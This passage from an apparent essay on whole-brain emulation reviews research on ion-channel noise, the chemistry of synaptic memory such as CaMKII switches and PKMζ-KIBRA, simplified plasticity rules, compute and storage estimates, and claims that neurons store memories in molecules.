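Some of this noise may be useful to the brain. Dudman and Nolan (2009), in *Stochastically Gating Ion Channels Enable Patterned Spike Firing*, modelled stellate cells, a type of neuron in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. The modelled cells had the same properties at rest whether their channels were random or averaged, but only random channels fully reproduced the clusters of spikes that real stellate cells fire. *Information theoretic analysis of proprioceptive encoding during finger flexion* found that, in monkeys, the irregularity of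 a neuron's firing often carried information about a finger's movement that the number of spikes did not. A model that averaged out this irregularity would lose that information.

Suitable random numbers can still reproduce effects like these, but independent values may not be enough. In Faisal and Laughlin's 60 trials, spikes from the same moment in the input sometimes split into an early and a late group, several milliseconds apart. This happened because the channels' closed states preserved a trace of earlier spikes for many milliseconds. The splitting disappeared when transitions between closed states followed their averages instead of occurring at random. A model that counts the channels in every state includes this effect automatically, but a model with uncorrelated noise would not reproduce the splitting.

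The cell may also regulate its electrical noise. When Cannon and colleagues replaced fast-switching leak channels with slow ones, the voltage fluctuations roughly tripled, though the average current stayed the same. A chemical change to a channel could have the same effect in a living neuron. An emulation would then need a variable for that change, which an ordinary electrical model doesn't have, but it wouldn't need to track the molecules that caused it.

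A harder version of the objection is that activity can look random without being random. The neurons modeled in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* follow fixed rules, yet their spikes look random. Replacing those spikes with random numbers at the same average rate could destroy whatever the neurons were computing together. So the emulation should use random numbers only for events that are random, such as channels opening and vesicles fusing, and calculate the spikes from those events.

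The scan also doesn't need to record whether each channel was open or closed. The emulation can choose the starting states at random, because they stop affecting the channels' behavior within milliseconds. The scan does need to record the results of past random events with lasting effects, such as a chemical switch flipping at a synapse, though the emulation can simulate future flips at random.

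## The chemistry of lasting changes in synaptic strength

A few seconds of strong activity can strengthen a synapse for months, whereas the effects of past activity on an ion channel disappear within milliseconds. An emulation with every synapse fixed at its scanned strength might have all its old memories, but it couldn't form lasting new ones unless the brain also stores memories outside synapses, as some researchers claim. Learning is therefore the strongest ordinary reason to include biochemistry in an emulation.

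Neuroscientists call a lasting increase in a synapse's strength long-term potentiation (LTP) and a lasting decrease long-term depression (LTD). They usually study both in slices of rat or mouse hippocampus. They stimulate the neurons in a set pattern and then measure, often for an hour or more, how strongly the synapses respond.

### How calcium can strengthen or weaken a synapse

Calcium triggers both LTP and LTD through calmodulin, which activates the kinase CaMKII and the phosphatase calcineurin. At the best-studied synapses of the hippocampus, LTP requires CaMKII and LTD requires calcineurin. Whether a synapse strengthens or weakens depends on how much calcium rises, how long it stays high and the pattern in which it arrives. Early models considered only the size of the rise, with a moderate rise weakening the synapse and a large one strengthening it.

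*A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity with geometrical readout* (Rodrigues, Tigaret and colleagues, 2023) simulates how the enzymes in a single synapse respond to calcium. After a burst of activity, calmodulin returns to its resting state in about half a second, CaMKII in about 10 seconds and calcineurin in about two minutes. Because the enzymes switch off so slowly, their activity builds up over many brief pulses of calcium, which averages out much of the randomness in each pulse.

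Small differences in the input can still change the result. In one experiment on rat synapses, researchers triggered an input spike 10 milliseconds before a spike in the receiving neuron and repeated this pairing 300 times in a minute. The synapses didn't change, but they became stronger when the receiving neuron fired twice in each pairing instead of once. In the model, the levels of both enzymes were needed to tell the two cases apart.

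### Memories that outlast their molecules

The molecules that store a change in synaptic strength don't last nearly as long as the memory. *The Stability of a Stochastic CaMKII Switch* (Miller, Zhabotinsky and colleagues, 2005) cites a measured average lifetime of 30 hours for the enzyme CaMKII at a synapse. If the cell removes CaMKII molecules at random, the chance that a particular one survives for 30 days is e^-24, or about 4 in 100 billion.

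Francis Crick in 1984 and John Lisman in 1985 independently proposed a solution. The cell could replace the molecules one at a time, and the remaining molecules could put each new one into the same state as the one it replaced. Lisman suggested that a kinase could do this by attaching phosphate groups to other copies of itself.

Miller and colleagues, including Lisman, simulated the individual molecules in such a switch. As in the model of spine 37, a CaMKII subunit can gain a phosphate only if a neighbour in its ring is active. In a ring without phosphates, adding the first requires two calmodulin molecules to bind side by side, which happens about once every 3.5 hours at resting calcium levels. Each further phosphate requires only one calmodulin molecule and takes about four minutes per available subunit.

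The phosphatase PP1 removes the phosphates. When there are few, it removes a given phosphate in about five minutes. When there are many, they occupy nearly all the PP1 molecules, and a given phosphate lasts almost an hour. The synapse therefore acts as a switch with two stable states, off with few phosphates and on with many. If a new enzyme arrives while the switch is on, it usually gains its phosphates long before the cell removes it. In the simulations, two seconds of high calcium turned the switch on, although it took tens of minutes to settle.

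Chance can also turn the switch off, mostly when the cell happens to remove several enzymes in quick succession. This becomes much less likely as the number of enzymes N grows. Each additional enzyme almost doubles the switch's average lifetime T:

T(N) ≈ T(4) × 2^(N − 4)

With four enzymes, the switch lasts for days to weeks. If four enzymes make it last one week, 16 would make it last 2^12 (4,096) weeks, or about 79 years. A typical synapse has about 30 of these enzymes in the dense layer of protein under its receptors.

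The simulations are good evidence that such a switch could work, but not that synapses use one. Miller and colleagues chose reaction rates that gave the switch two stable states, and adjusted the least certain rates to make the switch last as long as possible. The switch also needs a balance between kinase and phosphatase. Large, slow fluctuations in the numbers of both reduced the lifetime of a 16-enzyme switch to less than 10 years. The model in *Molecular Switches at the Synapse Emerge from Receptor and Kinase Traffic* also has two stable CaMKII states, but only after changes to some reactions and to the amount of PP1 near the receptors.

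Later measurements are evidence against the CaMKII switch. In living spines, CaMKII activity fades within seconds to minutes after stimulation. Miller's switch depends on the phosphatase PP1, but Rodrigues and colleagues also cite an experiment in which blocking PP1 did not significantly change how fast this activity faded.

### Why small volumes don't rule out a switch

In Upinder Bhalla's 2004 simulations, chemical switches became unreliable in volumes below a femtolitre. These results seem to rule out switches like Miller's in dendritic spines.

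But the number of molecules matters more than the volume. Miller and colleagues assume a very high concentration of CaMKII subunits, 400 micromoles per litre, so the 192 subunits of 16 enzymes take up only 0.0008 femtolitres. At 0.1 micromoles per litre, a whole spine would contain about six molecules of a substance, and a switch made of six molecules would soon flip by chance. A model that tracks only concentrations would misleadingly show both switches as lasting forever.

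An emulation could reproduce this without simulating the molecules, by storing whether each switch is on and its probabilities per second of turning on and off. Those probabilities would have to come from a detailed simulation or from experiments, and they depend strongly on the synapse. A synapse with 12 enzymes would lose its memory about 16 times as fast as one with 16. If a scan gave every synapse an average CaMKII count, some memories would last far too long and others not long enough. The details of the enzyme can matter too. *Subunit exchange enhances information retention by CaMKII in dendritic spines* uses a model with 15 CaMKII states instead of two, in which the enzymes retain information better when they can swap subunits with each other.

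### KIBRA and PKMζ

There is better experimental evidence that another pair of proteins, PKMζ and KIBRA, maintains memories. PKMζ is a kinase that lacks the part that switches related kinases off, so it is always active. KIBRA is a scaffolding protein that can hold PKMζ in place at a synapse.

In *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found more pairs of KIBRA and PKMζ in slices of mouse hippocampus three hours after inducing LTP. When they added ζ-stat, a drug that keeps the two proteins apart, the strengthened synapses returned to their original strength, while unstimulated synapses in the same slices were unaffected. The strength didn't come back after they washed the drug out, although they could still induce LTP at other synapses. This suggests that the drug erased the stored change rather than hiding it.

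The researchers also trained mice to avoid part of a rotating platform where they would get a shock. A day later, they gave some of the mice ζ-stat in the hippocampus. Two days after that, these mice had forgotten the location of the shock, but they could learn a new one. A second blocker, a peptide called K-ZAP, erased a four-week-old memory, although PKMζ molecules seem to last only days. Neither blocker affected this kind of memory in mice without PKMζ, so side effects probably don't explain the memory loss.

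The mechanism isn't universal. In a different test, ζ-stat in the hippocampus didn't erase normal mice's memory of a place where they had received a shock. An emulation might therefore need variables for several ways of maintaining a memory.

An older objection is that mice without PKMζ can still form long-term memories. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues report in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* that a related kinase takes over in these mice. When they deleted the genes for both kinases in the hippocampus, LTP lasted only one to two hours, and the mice showed short-term but not long-term memory of the shock zone. This answers the objection well, but it is weaker evidence about how the brain keeps memories. The researchers deleted the second gene three weeks before training, so the mice may never have formed a long-term memory. The evidence on keeping memories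 still comes mainly from experiments with the blockers, and largely from one group and its collaborators.

It is less certain how the pairs could survive the loss of their molecules. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, argue that single pairs would eventually fall apart and disappear. In their model, groups of three or more pairs can last because the rest of the group holds together while new molecules replace lost ones. The AI program AlphaFold 3, which models the shapes of proteins, predicts that ζ-stat binds where the pairs join into groups. In the paper's experiment with five mice per condition, ζ-stat also erased four-week-old memories. That fits the model, but the researchers haven't observed the groups in a synapse.

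The amounts of these proteins also matter. According to *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family*, mice have worse spatial memory if researchers delete KIBRA from certain neurons or raise its level to about 2.5 times normal.

If this mechanism is right, two synapses that are equally strong today may not both be strong tomorrow, and a scan that recorded only strength would miss the difference between them. An emulation could represent this difference with one more number per synapse, the amount of the KIBRA-PKMζ complex. The complexes seem to take two to three hours to form, so the emulation could update that number about once a minute.

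### From 80 variables to two

Rodrigues and colleagues' model is a useful test of how much chemistry is needed to predict whether a synapse will change. It has roughly 80 variables, based on a count of the states in the paper. About 45 track how many receptors and channels are in each state, and 17 cover calmodulin, CaMKII and calcineurin. The model treats the opening of receptors and channels and the release of glutamate from vesicles as random events. It represents calcium and the enzymes as concentrations, and the spine as one well-mixed volume.

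The researchers plotted the level of CaMKII against that of calcineurin and drew two regions on the graph, one for LTP and one for LTD, instead of simulating how the enzymes change the number of AMPA receptors. A slow variable rises while the enzyme levels are in the LTP region and decays when they are outside it. This variable sets the rate at which 100 units, each worth 1% of the synapse's strength, switch to a stronger state. The LTD region works in the same way, but the levels must stay in it for longer.

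With one set of parameters, the model reproduced the results of nine published experiments that varied the timing and frequency of spikes, the age of the animals, the temperature, and the calcium and magnesium around the cells. This agreement is partly a result of fitting, because the researchers used data from four of the experiments to place the two regions. They note that other parameter values might fit equally well. The model covers only the first 30 to 60 minutes after stimulation, before newly made proteins become important.

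When the researchers replaced the random behavior of the receptors and channels with its average, their model predicted different changes in synaptic strength. They could still treat the enzymes as averages, so simulating this synapse seems to require random channels but only averaged chemistry, as with the Purkinje dendrite.

Michael Graupner and Nicolas Brunel proposed a much simpler model in 2012. It has only two variables per synapse, calcium c and strength ρ, which lies between 0 and 1. Each spike on either side of the synapse raises c by a fixed amount, and c then decays. The strength follows

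τ dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ)(0.5 − ρ) + γ_p(1 − ρ)[c > θ_p] − γ_d ρ[c > θ_d] + noise

where τ sets how fast the strength changes. A square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The synapse therefore strengthens at a rate set by γ_p while calcium is above the threshold θ_p, and weakens at a rate set by γ_d while calcium is above a lower threshold θ_d. The first term pushes ρ towards 0 if it is below 0.5 and towards 1 if it is above. It replaces the whole CaMKII switch with a single line of arithmetic.

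This rule reproduces many experiments on the timing, rate and number of spikes. But it couldn't fit the experiments that Rodrigues and colleagues started from, such as the one in which a second spike in each pairing changed the result. Two rules based only on spike timing also failed. In the 80-variable model, spikes weaken and vesicles run out during long stimulation, and the simple rule leaves out both effects.

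A reduced rule may also fail under conditions different from those in which researchers measured it. Many experiments use more calcium around the cells than a living brain has. Rodrigues and colleagues reproduced data in which the same pairs of spikes weakened the synapse at 1.8 millimoles of calcium per litre but strengthened it at 3. An emulation that used a rule fitted at the higher calcium level could strengthen synapses that the brain would weaken.

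In 2022, Giuseppe Chindemi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by combining a version of the two-variable rule with detailed electrical models of neurons in the cortex. One set of parameters then accounted for the available results on several types of connection between pyramidal cells, because the shapes of the cells and the positions of the synapses produced the differences in calcium. At the calcium level of a living brain, their model predicts quite different changes from those seen in slices. An emulation will have detailed electrical models anyway, so it could use them in the same way.

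Some of the failures may also matter less in a living brain, where spikes are irregular. When Rodrigues and colleagues shifted each spike at random by about 50 milliseconds, three stimulation patterns that had produced different results all produced the same one. They conclude that the exact timing of individual pairs of spikes probably matters little for learning in the hippocampus. Their model's results still conflict with the textbook idea that more firing by both neurons always strengthens a synapse more, because strengthening peaked when the receiving neuron fired about 10 times a second and fell at higher rates.

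Between two variables and 80, modellers have several options. Bhalla's HillTau method, published in 2021, replaces a chain of reactions with an equation of the form

dy/dt = (y_∞(x) − y)/τ

where x is the input signal, y is the output, y_∞ is the level that y would eventually reach, and τ is how long it takes to get there. Bhalla used it to reproduce standard signalling circuits, including a synaptic switch, and found it 100 to over 1,000 times as fast as solving the full reaction equations. But y is a smooth average, so the modeller has to add any random flips separately.

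Other reduced models cover the hours after stimulation, which Rodrigues and colleagues leave out. A weakly stimulated synapse normally returns to its old strength. But if strong activity elsewhere makes the neuron produce certain proteins, the synapse can capture some of them and stay strong. *State Based Model of Long-Term Potentiation and Synaptic Tagging and Capture* (Barrett, Billings and colleagues, 2009) reproduces this by letting each synapse move randomly among a set of states, at rates that depend on the stimulation. *Memory consolidation and improvement by synaptic tagging and capture* combines the same process with a calcium rule in a network of simple spiking neurons.

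### What a simple rule could lose

Critics of simplified brain models argue that a network whose synapses follow a simple rule can't learn as a brain does, because learning depends on chemical processes that run over milliseconds to hours. A rule fitted to an hour of regular stimulation in a slice of brain tissue doesn't account for sleep, dopamine, neighbouring synapses or what happened to the synapse a week earlier, all of which can affect whether it changes.

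This is a serious objection because errors in learning accumulate. An error in the state of an ion channel disappears within milliseconds, but if a rule made synapses 0.1% too strong each day, the error would compound to 44% after a year.

How much error a synapse can tolerate depends on how precisely the brain sets its strength. Bartol's group estimated this in 2015 from reconstructed rat hippocampus, using the volume of the spine as a stand-in for strength. Sometimes one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite, so both have experienced nearly the same activity. The spines in such pairs typically varied in volume by only about 8%, while spines in general differed by a factor of up to about 60. This leaves room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, each roughly 17% larger than the last, or

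log_2(26) ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse

The estimate relies on few pairs, but it gives a useful standard. A drift of 0.1% a day would add up to an 8% error in 11 weeks.

The first term in Graupner and Brunel's rule would correct such a drift by pulling each strength back to 0 or 1, but then the synapse could store only one bit in the long run. A CaMKII switch also stores only one bit. To represent 26 sizes with equal on-off switches, a synapse would need 25 of them. At 15 enzymes per switch, that would take 375 enzymes, but a typical synapse has about 30. So if synapses keep 26 distinct sizes for years, something other than a set of CaMKII switches must maintain them.

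Two variables are therefore probably too few, but that's a weak argument for simulating molecules. If dopamine changes how a synapse learns, the learning rule needs dopamine as an input and perhaps a few more variables. A model with every known reaction could drift just as badly, because biochemists know many of the reaction rates only roughly, and the more rates a model has, the harder they are to fit.

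### What it costs to simulate learning

Suppose that an emulation does include a fair amount of chemistry, with 100 substances at each synapse. If the program uses 100 to 1,000 operations per update and updates each substance 10 to 100 times a second, the total is:

10^15 synapses × 100 substances × (100 to 1,000) operations × (10 to 100) updates per second = 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPS

This is between a tenth and ten times the corrected estimate of 10^21 FLOPS for a purely electrical model. At its theoretical peak, LineShine would take between 37 seconds and about an hour to simulate one second of brain activity.

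The total of 10^25 FLOPS that Sandberg and Bostrom give for the same number of substances is higher mainly because of its 10,000 updates a second. But a program only has to update a substance often enough to follow its changes. If the program makes 50 updates in the time a quantity takes to change substantially, each update changes it by about 2%:

| Quantity | Time it takes to change | Updates per second |
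|---|---|---|
| Free calcium in a spine | 10 milliseconds | 5,000 |
| Active calmodulin | 0.5 seconds | 100 |
| Active CaMKII | 10 seconds | 5 |
| Active calcineurin | 2 minutes | 0.4 |
| KIBRA-PKMζ complexes | 2 to 3 hours | 0.005 |

Fast reactions inside a slow process can prevent this. Calmodulin as a whole takes half a second to settle, but some of its calcium ions leave at a rate of 2,000 per second. A program that simulated each binding reaction in the simplest way would need time steps well under a millisecond. To use longer time steps, the modeller has to replace the fast reactions with their combined result, as HillTau does.

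Calcium is the main exception, because the emulation can't average it over a tenth of a second. A brief, high pulse activates far more calmodulin than the same amount of calcium spread out evenly, because calmodulin needs several ions at once. But only calcium and the substances that react with it directly need short time steps. With ten such substances, 50 operations per update and 10^4 updates a second, they add 5×10^21 FLOPS, which is within the range above. The program could avoid most of this computation by taking short steps only while calcium is high.

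The table compares these estimates with others. The first row assumes that ten spikes a second reach each synapse from either side, and that the program does 100 operations per spike and none between spikes.

| Model | FLOPS for a brain |
|---|---|
| Two-variable calcium rule | 10^18 |
| 100 slow substances per synapse | 10^20 to 10^22 |
| Roadmap level 6, metabolites | 10^25 |
| Rodrigues and colleagues' model at its reported speed | 5×10^25 |
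| Spine 37 with CaMKII, tracked as particles | 3×10^30 |

The figure for Rodrigues and colleagues' model assumes one core of 5×10^10 FLOPS per synapse, because the model takes about one minute of processor time to simulate one minute. This is tens of thousands of times as fast as the particle simulation of spine 37, but thousands of times too slow to meet the estimate for slow substances. It is slow partly because the program simulates every random channel opening at its exact time and gives each synapse its own simplified neuron. An emulation would simulate each neuron once for all its synapses. Even so, 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPS is a target for well-written software, and existing programs are far from reaching it.

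Memory could be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Storing the amounts of 100 substances at each of 10^15 synapses, at four bytes per amount, would take 400 petabytes, compared with the 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for an electrical simulation. The processors would also have to read and write much of this data several times a second. Storing only the strength of each synapse, at 4.7 bits of precision, would take 0.6 petabytes, although a program that adds up small changes needs more bits while it runs.

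All of these estimates except the particle simulation treat each spine as well mixed. If the outcome depended on high calcium concentrations within a few tens of nanometres of a channel, the emulation would need small voxels as well as short steps. Simulating ten substances in voxels 20 nanometres wide would take about 5×10^27 FLOPS, roughly a million times as much as treating each spine as one volume. Such small voxels seem unnecessary for CaMKII in spine 37, since the enzyme's location barely affected the outcome.

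## Claims that single cells store memories in molecules

In the learning models described so far, memories are stored in the strengths of synapses, and chemistry only sets or maintains those strengths. A minority of researchers think that neurons store at least some memories in molecules inside the cell instead. If they are right, a scan that recorded only the strength of every synapse would miss some of a person's memories. Emulating those memories could still take little computing power, because storing a molecule's state takes far less than simulating how the molecule moves and reacts.

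### Why synapses might be a poor place for numbers

Randy Gallistel, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, has made the best-known case against the idea that synapses store memories, including in *The physical basis of memory* (2021). His argument starts from the fact that animals remember quantities. An animal that hears a tone before each delivery of food learns how long the delay is. Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) write in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* that the number of trials this takes depends on the average time between rewards divided by the time from signal to reward. With food every 100 seconds and a tone 10 seconds before it, this ratio is 10. Doubling both times leaves the ratio unchanged, so the animal should need the same number of trials. To calculate the ratio, a brain seems to need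 both durations in a form it can do arithmetic on.

Storing a duration requires a code in which each duration produces its own physical change. A synapse's strength looks unsuitable because it depends on many things. A few pairings at one interval could leave a synapse as strong as many pairings at another, so the interval couldn't be worked out from the strength. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Most Neuroscientists Are Wrong About the Brain*, Gallistel says that neuroscientists are usually stumped or refuse to answer when he asks how a synapse could store a number. He had most recently asked about 20 leading neuroscientists at a workshop at MIT.

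DNA and RNA have no such problem. Each base in a strand is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, and a strand of ten bases can represent any of about a million numbers. Molecules can also compute. Bray (1995), in *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells*, describes circuits of proteins that amplify, add up and store signals, and control the behaviour of single-celled organisms, which have no nervous system. In 2022, Hessameddin Akhlaghpour showed that enzymes that cut and join RNA at marked places could in principle carry out any computation a computer can. Engineers design a computer so that its physics doesn't interfere with its program, but Anthony Bell argued in 1999 that the brain has no such separation. If so, it might also lack the scale separation that emulation depends on.

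But networks can store numbers in synapses by spreading each number across many of them. A number written in binary is a pattern of ones and zeros, and in models of associative memory, a network recalls whole patterns. Sandberg and Bostrom cite such models that store slightly under one bit per synapse. Gallistel's argument therefore shows at most that synapses are an awkward place to store numbers the brain uses in arithmetic. Even if RNA would store memories better, that is weak evidence that brains use it.

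### Thagard's count of proteins

The philosopher Paul Thagard put a figure on computation by molecules in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002). He was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had estimated the brain's speed from its neurons:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2×10^16 calculations per second

Thagard counts every protein as a small processor instead. He multiplies a billion proteins per cell by 100 billion neurons and gives the result as 10^17. He then supposes that a neuron that releases hormones can influence a million others, which leads to:

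10^17 proteins × 10^6 neurons influenced = 10^23 calculations per second

The first product should be 10^20, since it multiplies a billion by 100 billion, and correcting it raises the total to 10^26. The units are also wrong, because the calculation doesn't include a rate. Multiplying proteins by the neurons that one neuron can influence gives, at best, a number of connections. Multiplying the corrected total by Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second would give 2×10^28 calculations per second. The 10^23 FLOPS for proteins in Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix comes from the uncorrected calculation.

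It makes more sense to count how often proteins change state than to track their positions. Suppose that each of the brain's 4×10^21 proteins changes state ten times a second, like a kinase that attaches ten phosphates a second, and that each change takes 1,000 operations to simulate. The total is 4×10^25 FLOPS, a hundred-thousandth of what it takes to track every protein's position. This estimate is probably still far too high, since many proteins are structural and rarely change state.

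Thagard's argument doesn't depend on the figure, and he doesn't think models of the mind have to be molecular. His main evidence is that hormones and other signals outside synapses shape emotions and therefore decisions. Including these signals in an emulation takes little computing power, because they can be represented as concentrations on a coarse grid.

### A neuron that learns a time interval

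The best experimental evidence for memory inside a cell comes from eyeblink conditioning. If a tone always comes a fixed time before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum control this blink. They normally fire 40 to 80 times a second, inhibiting the neurons they connect to. After training, the tone makes them pause, and the pause triggers the blink.

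In most models, the timing comes from outside the Purkinje cell. The tone reaches the cell through parallel fibres, the thin axons of many small neurons. If different fibres were most active at different delays after the tone, the cell could learn the interval by changing the strength of the synapses that were active at the right moment.

Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tested this in ferrets at Lund University by stimulating the parallel fibres directly. They used evenly spaced electrical pulses in place of the tone, and stimulated the climbing fibre, the cell's other excitatory input, in place of the puff of air. The pulses carried no information about the interval, but the Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right time, even when a drug blocked the inhibitory neurons around them.

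Gallistel and colleagues, who include some of the Lund researchers, later analysed 22 such cells trial by trial. The cells had learned intervals of 0.15 to 0.3 seconds. For some of them, the pulses continued for four times as long as the interval, and the cells resumed firing well before the pulses stopped, so the end of the stimulation can't have been the cue to resume. The pause was usually a single long gap between two spikes, and it began abruptly, whereas inhibition that built up gradually should have slowed the firing first.

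Johansson and Hesslow (2014), in *Theoretical considerations for understanding a Purkinje cell timing mechanism*, add that Purkinje cells trained on a 150-millisecond interval responded the same way to 8 pulses within 17.5 milliseconds as to 81 pulses over 800 milliseconds. The first few pulses seem to start a timer that later ones don't affect.

Critics point out that stimulating an axon also sends spikes backwards along it, and these might reach the Purkinje cell by another route that supplies the timing. Gallistel and colleagues reply that the known backward route leads to Golgi cells, which don't inhibit Purkinje cells. Nearby stellate cells do inhibit them, but blocking this inhibition with a drug left the pause intact, while blocking mGluR7, a receptor for glutamate from the parallel fibres, abolished it. These are good answers, but the argument still depends on ruling out alternatives,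 and the recordings come from one laboratory. In *The Coding Question* (2017), Gallistel places the memory somewhere in a chain of reactions inside the cell, but nobody has identified the molecule that holds it.

The memory is also small. Animals can learn blink intervals from about 0.1 to 2 seconds, and the end of a cell's pause typically varied from trial to trial by 22% of its average time. If each distinguishable interval is 22% longer than the last, the number of bits is

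log_2(ln(2/0.1) / ln(1.22)) ≈ log_2(15) ≈ 3.9

This is less than the 4.7 bits that Bartol's group estimated for a single synapse. The stored value may be more precise than the pause, since some of the variation in the pause probably arises when the cell uses the value.

The cells respond so quickly that they probably don't store this memory in DNA or RNA. In cells trained on the shortest interval, the pause often began within 20 milliseconds of the signal. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA processes roughly 50 bases a second, or about one base in that time. A protein would also take more than a second to diffuse even 10 micrometres to or from the nucleus. The cells more likely store the interval in proteins near the membrane, perhaps at the synapses themselves. That would still mean memory is not only synaptic strength, but an emulation could handle it with a few more variables per synapse.

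Johansson and Hesslow suggest that the cell has a small set of molecular timers with fixed delays, for example 150, 250 and 350 milliseconds, and that learning selects a mixture of them, much as three types of cone in the eye can represent every visible colour. With those three timers, the emulation would need to store only three numbers.

*A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell* (Majoral, Zemmar and Vicente, 2020) uses known reactions instead. In the model, signals from the parallel fibres release calcium from stores inside the cell, and each pairing of these signals with one from the climbing fibre makes the next release larger. A regulatory protein therefore becomes active earlier each time, until it becomes active just before the climbing fibre's signal. The model learned intervals from 150 to 1,000 milliseconds within 70 pairings. It learned the shortest interval in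 11 pairings, while one of the real cells showed a clear pause only after about 250 trials. The model does not include a mechanism for keeping the memory beyond the short term, but it shows that calcium and a handful of proteins, reacting with ordinary kinetics, can learn an interval.

Even if all 10^15 synapses in the brain needed this chemistry, simulating it would take 5×10^20 FLOPS, half the corrected estimate for a purely electrical model. This assumes ten substances at each synapse, 50 operations to update each substance and 1,000 updates a second. Purkinje cells have only a tiny fraction of the brain's synapses, so the real figure should be far lower.

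### RNA from trained sea slugs

A more dramatic claim is that RNA can carry a memory from one animal to another. *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on *Aplysia*, a sea slug with about 20,000 neurons. A touch on the siphon normally makes the slug withdraw it for about a second. After two days of electric shocks to the tail, the slugs kept it withdrawn for 56 seconds on average.

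The researchers extracted RNA from the nervous systems of trained slugs and injected it into untrained ones. Each recipient got 70 micrograms, taken from four or five donors. A day later, seven recipients kept their siphons withdrawn for an average of 38.0 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for seven slugs that got RNA from unshocked donors. The person who timed the reflex didn't know which treatment each slug had received.

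The effect seems to depend on DNA methylation, in which cells change how active genes are by attaching small chemical tags to DNA. In seven slugs given RNA from trained donors and a drug that blocks methylation, the reflex averaged 1.4 seconds, compared with 35.7 seconds in three slugs given the same RNA without the drug. In a dish, RNA from trained slugs made sensory neurons fire 57% more spikes in response to a fixed current, and RNA from untrained slugs did not. Motor neurons didn't become more excitable.

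The groups are small, but the differences between them are large. It is harder to tell what the RNA carried. Sensitization is a general increase in how strongly an animal reacts, so the RNA may simply have made sensory neurons more excitable, as a hormone might, without recording anything about the shocks. The donors with a strong reflex had also received repeated shocks, while the control donors had not, so RNA produced in response to stress or injury could explain the result. A better test would give two groups of donors the same number of shocks but teach them different things, then check whether each recipient acquired its own donors' memory.

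David Glanzman, who led this work, also co-wrote a more cautious review. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) say that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, though the evidence is not yet conclusive.

In 2025, experiments on mice by Johannes Gräff's group in Lausanne tied memory to gene regulation more precisely. The group used a modified form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make one gene, Arc, more or less accessible in neurons that had been active during learning, without altering the gene's sequence. Reducing access to the gene weakened the mice's memory of a place where they had received a shock, increasing access strengthened it, and the researchers could reverse the effect in the same animal. But Arc's protein helps to regulate AMPA receptors at synapses, so the gene may control how the neuron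 uses its synapses without storing the memory itself.

Priya Rajasethupathy's group at Rockefeller University found genes in the thalamus and cortex that mice need to keep a memory for weeks, but not to form it. The genes seem to act one after another, on longer and longer timescales. An emulation could include such processes with very little additional computing power. Updating the activity of 100 genes in each of 10^11 neurons once a minute, at 50 operations each, takes about 10^13 FLOPS.

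### Memories that outlast their synapses

Some evidence suggests that memory storage involves more than synapses, though nobody knows what else. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* cites studies of *Aplysia* and of the mammalian hippocampus in which a long-term memory survived even though the changes in synaptic strength did not. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe dendritic spines that disappear when hippocampal neurons get cold and reappear in the same places when they warm up. Something must mark those places, but it could be the axon across the synapse or protein left behind in the dendrite.

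Legéndy (2016), in *Synaptic and extrasynaptic traces of long-term memory*, argues that synapses change so much within hours that memories lasting decades need a molecular backup. Because the molecules would not have to describe the memory in any detail, the theory is easier to believe than the idea of a "memory molecule" for each fact, and there could be far fewer bits to scan.

*The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) proposes that molecules inside the cell store a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce what the senses detect. For instance, the model might include the fact that dogs bark often and foxes seldom do. Synapses store what the brain needs to infer causes from what it senses, such as concluding from a bark that a dog is probably nearby. An emulation built only from synapses might then interpret familiar situations correctly at first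 but learn badly from new ones, because it would lack the generative model. A short test of old memories wouldn't reveal this problem.

Most respondents to the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues favoured synapses over molecular detail, but their answers also show that the question is unsettled. When asked whether anyone could in principle read a specific memory from a static map of a whole brain, including its biomolecules, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 15.2% chose chemical and electrical gradients.

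The median respondent gave a 40% chance that a preserved brain could yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories, given only general knowledge of how that species' neurons behave. The median rose to 62% if recordings had been made from the same brain before preservation, so much of the doubt seems to be about how an individual's neurons behave electrically. Some respondents called their own answers wild speculation, so these percentages mostly reflect uncertainty.

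### Storing a molecular memory and running it

People often confuse how much information a scan has to read from the tissue and a computer has to store with how much computing power the emulation needs to use that information. The computing power depends on how often neurons read or change the information.

Suppose that each of the brain's 10^11 neurons keeps a million bits in molecules, which would fit in 500,000 bases of RNA. Storing all of this would take 10^17 bits, or 12.5 petabytes. The table compares this with smaller and larger possibilities. Its methylation row assumes about 56 million sites per cell at one bit each, and its last row assumes 10 picograms of RNA per neuron.

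| What each neuron stores | Bits per neuron | Storage for a brain |
|---|---|---|
| One time interval | 4 | 50 gigabytes |
| Assumed molecular memory | 10^6 | 12.5 petabytes |
| Every common methylation site | 6×10^7 | 750 petabytes |
| Every base of all its RNA | 4×10^10 | 500,000 petabytes |

The assumed memory would take several times the 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for an electrical simulation. Even the last row would need only about 3% of the world's digital storage in 2025, and most of that would describe ordinary RNA from ribosomes.

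The computing power is a separate product:

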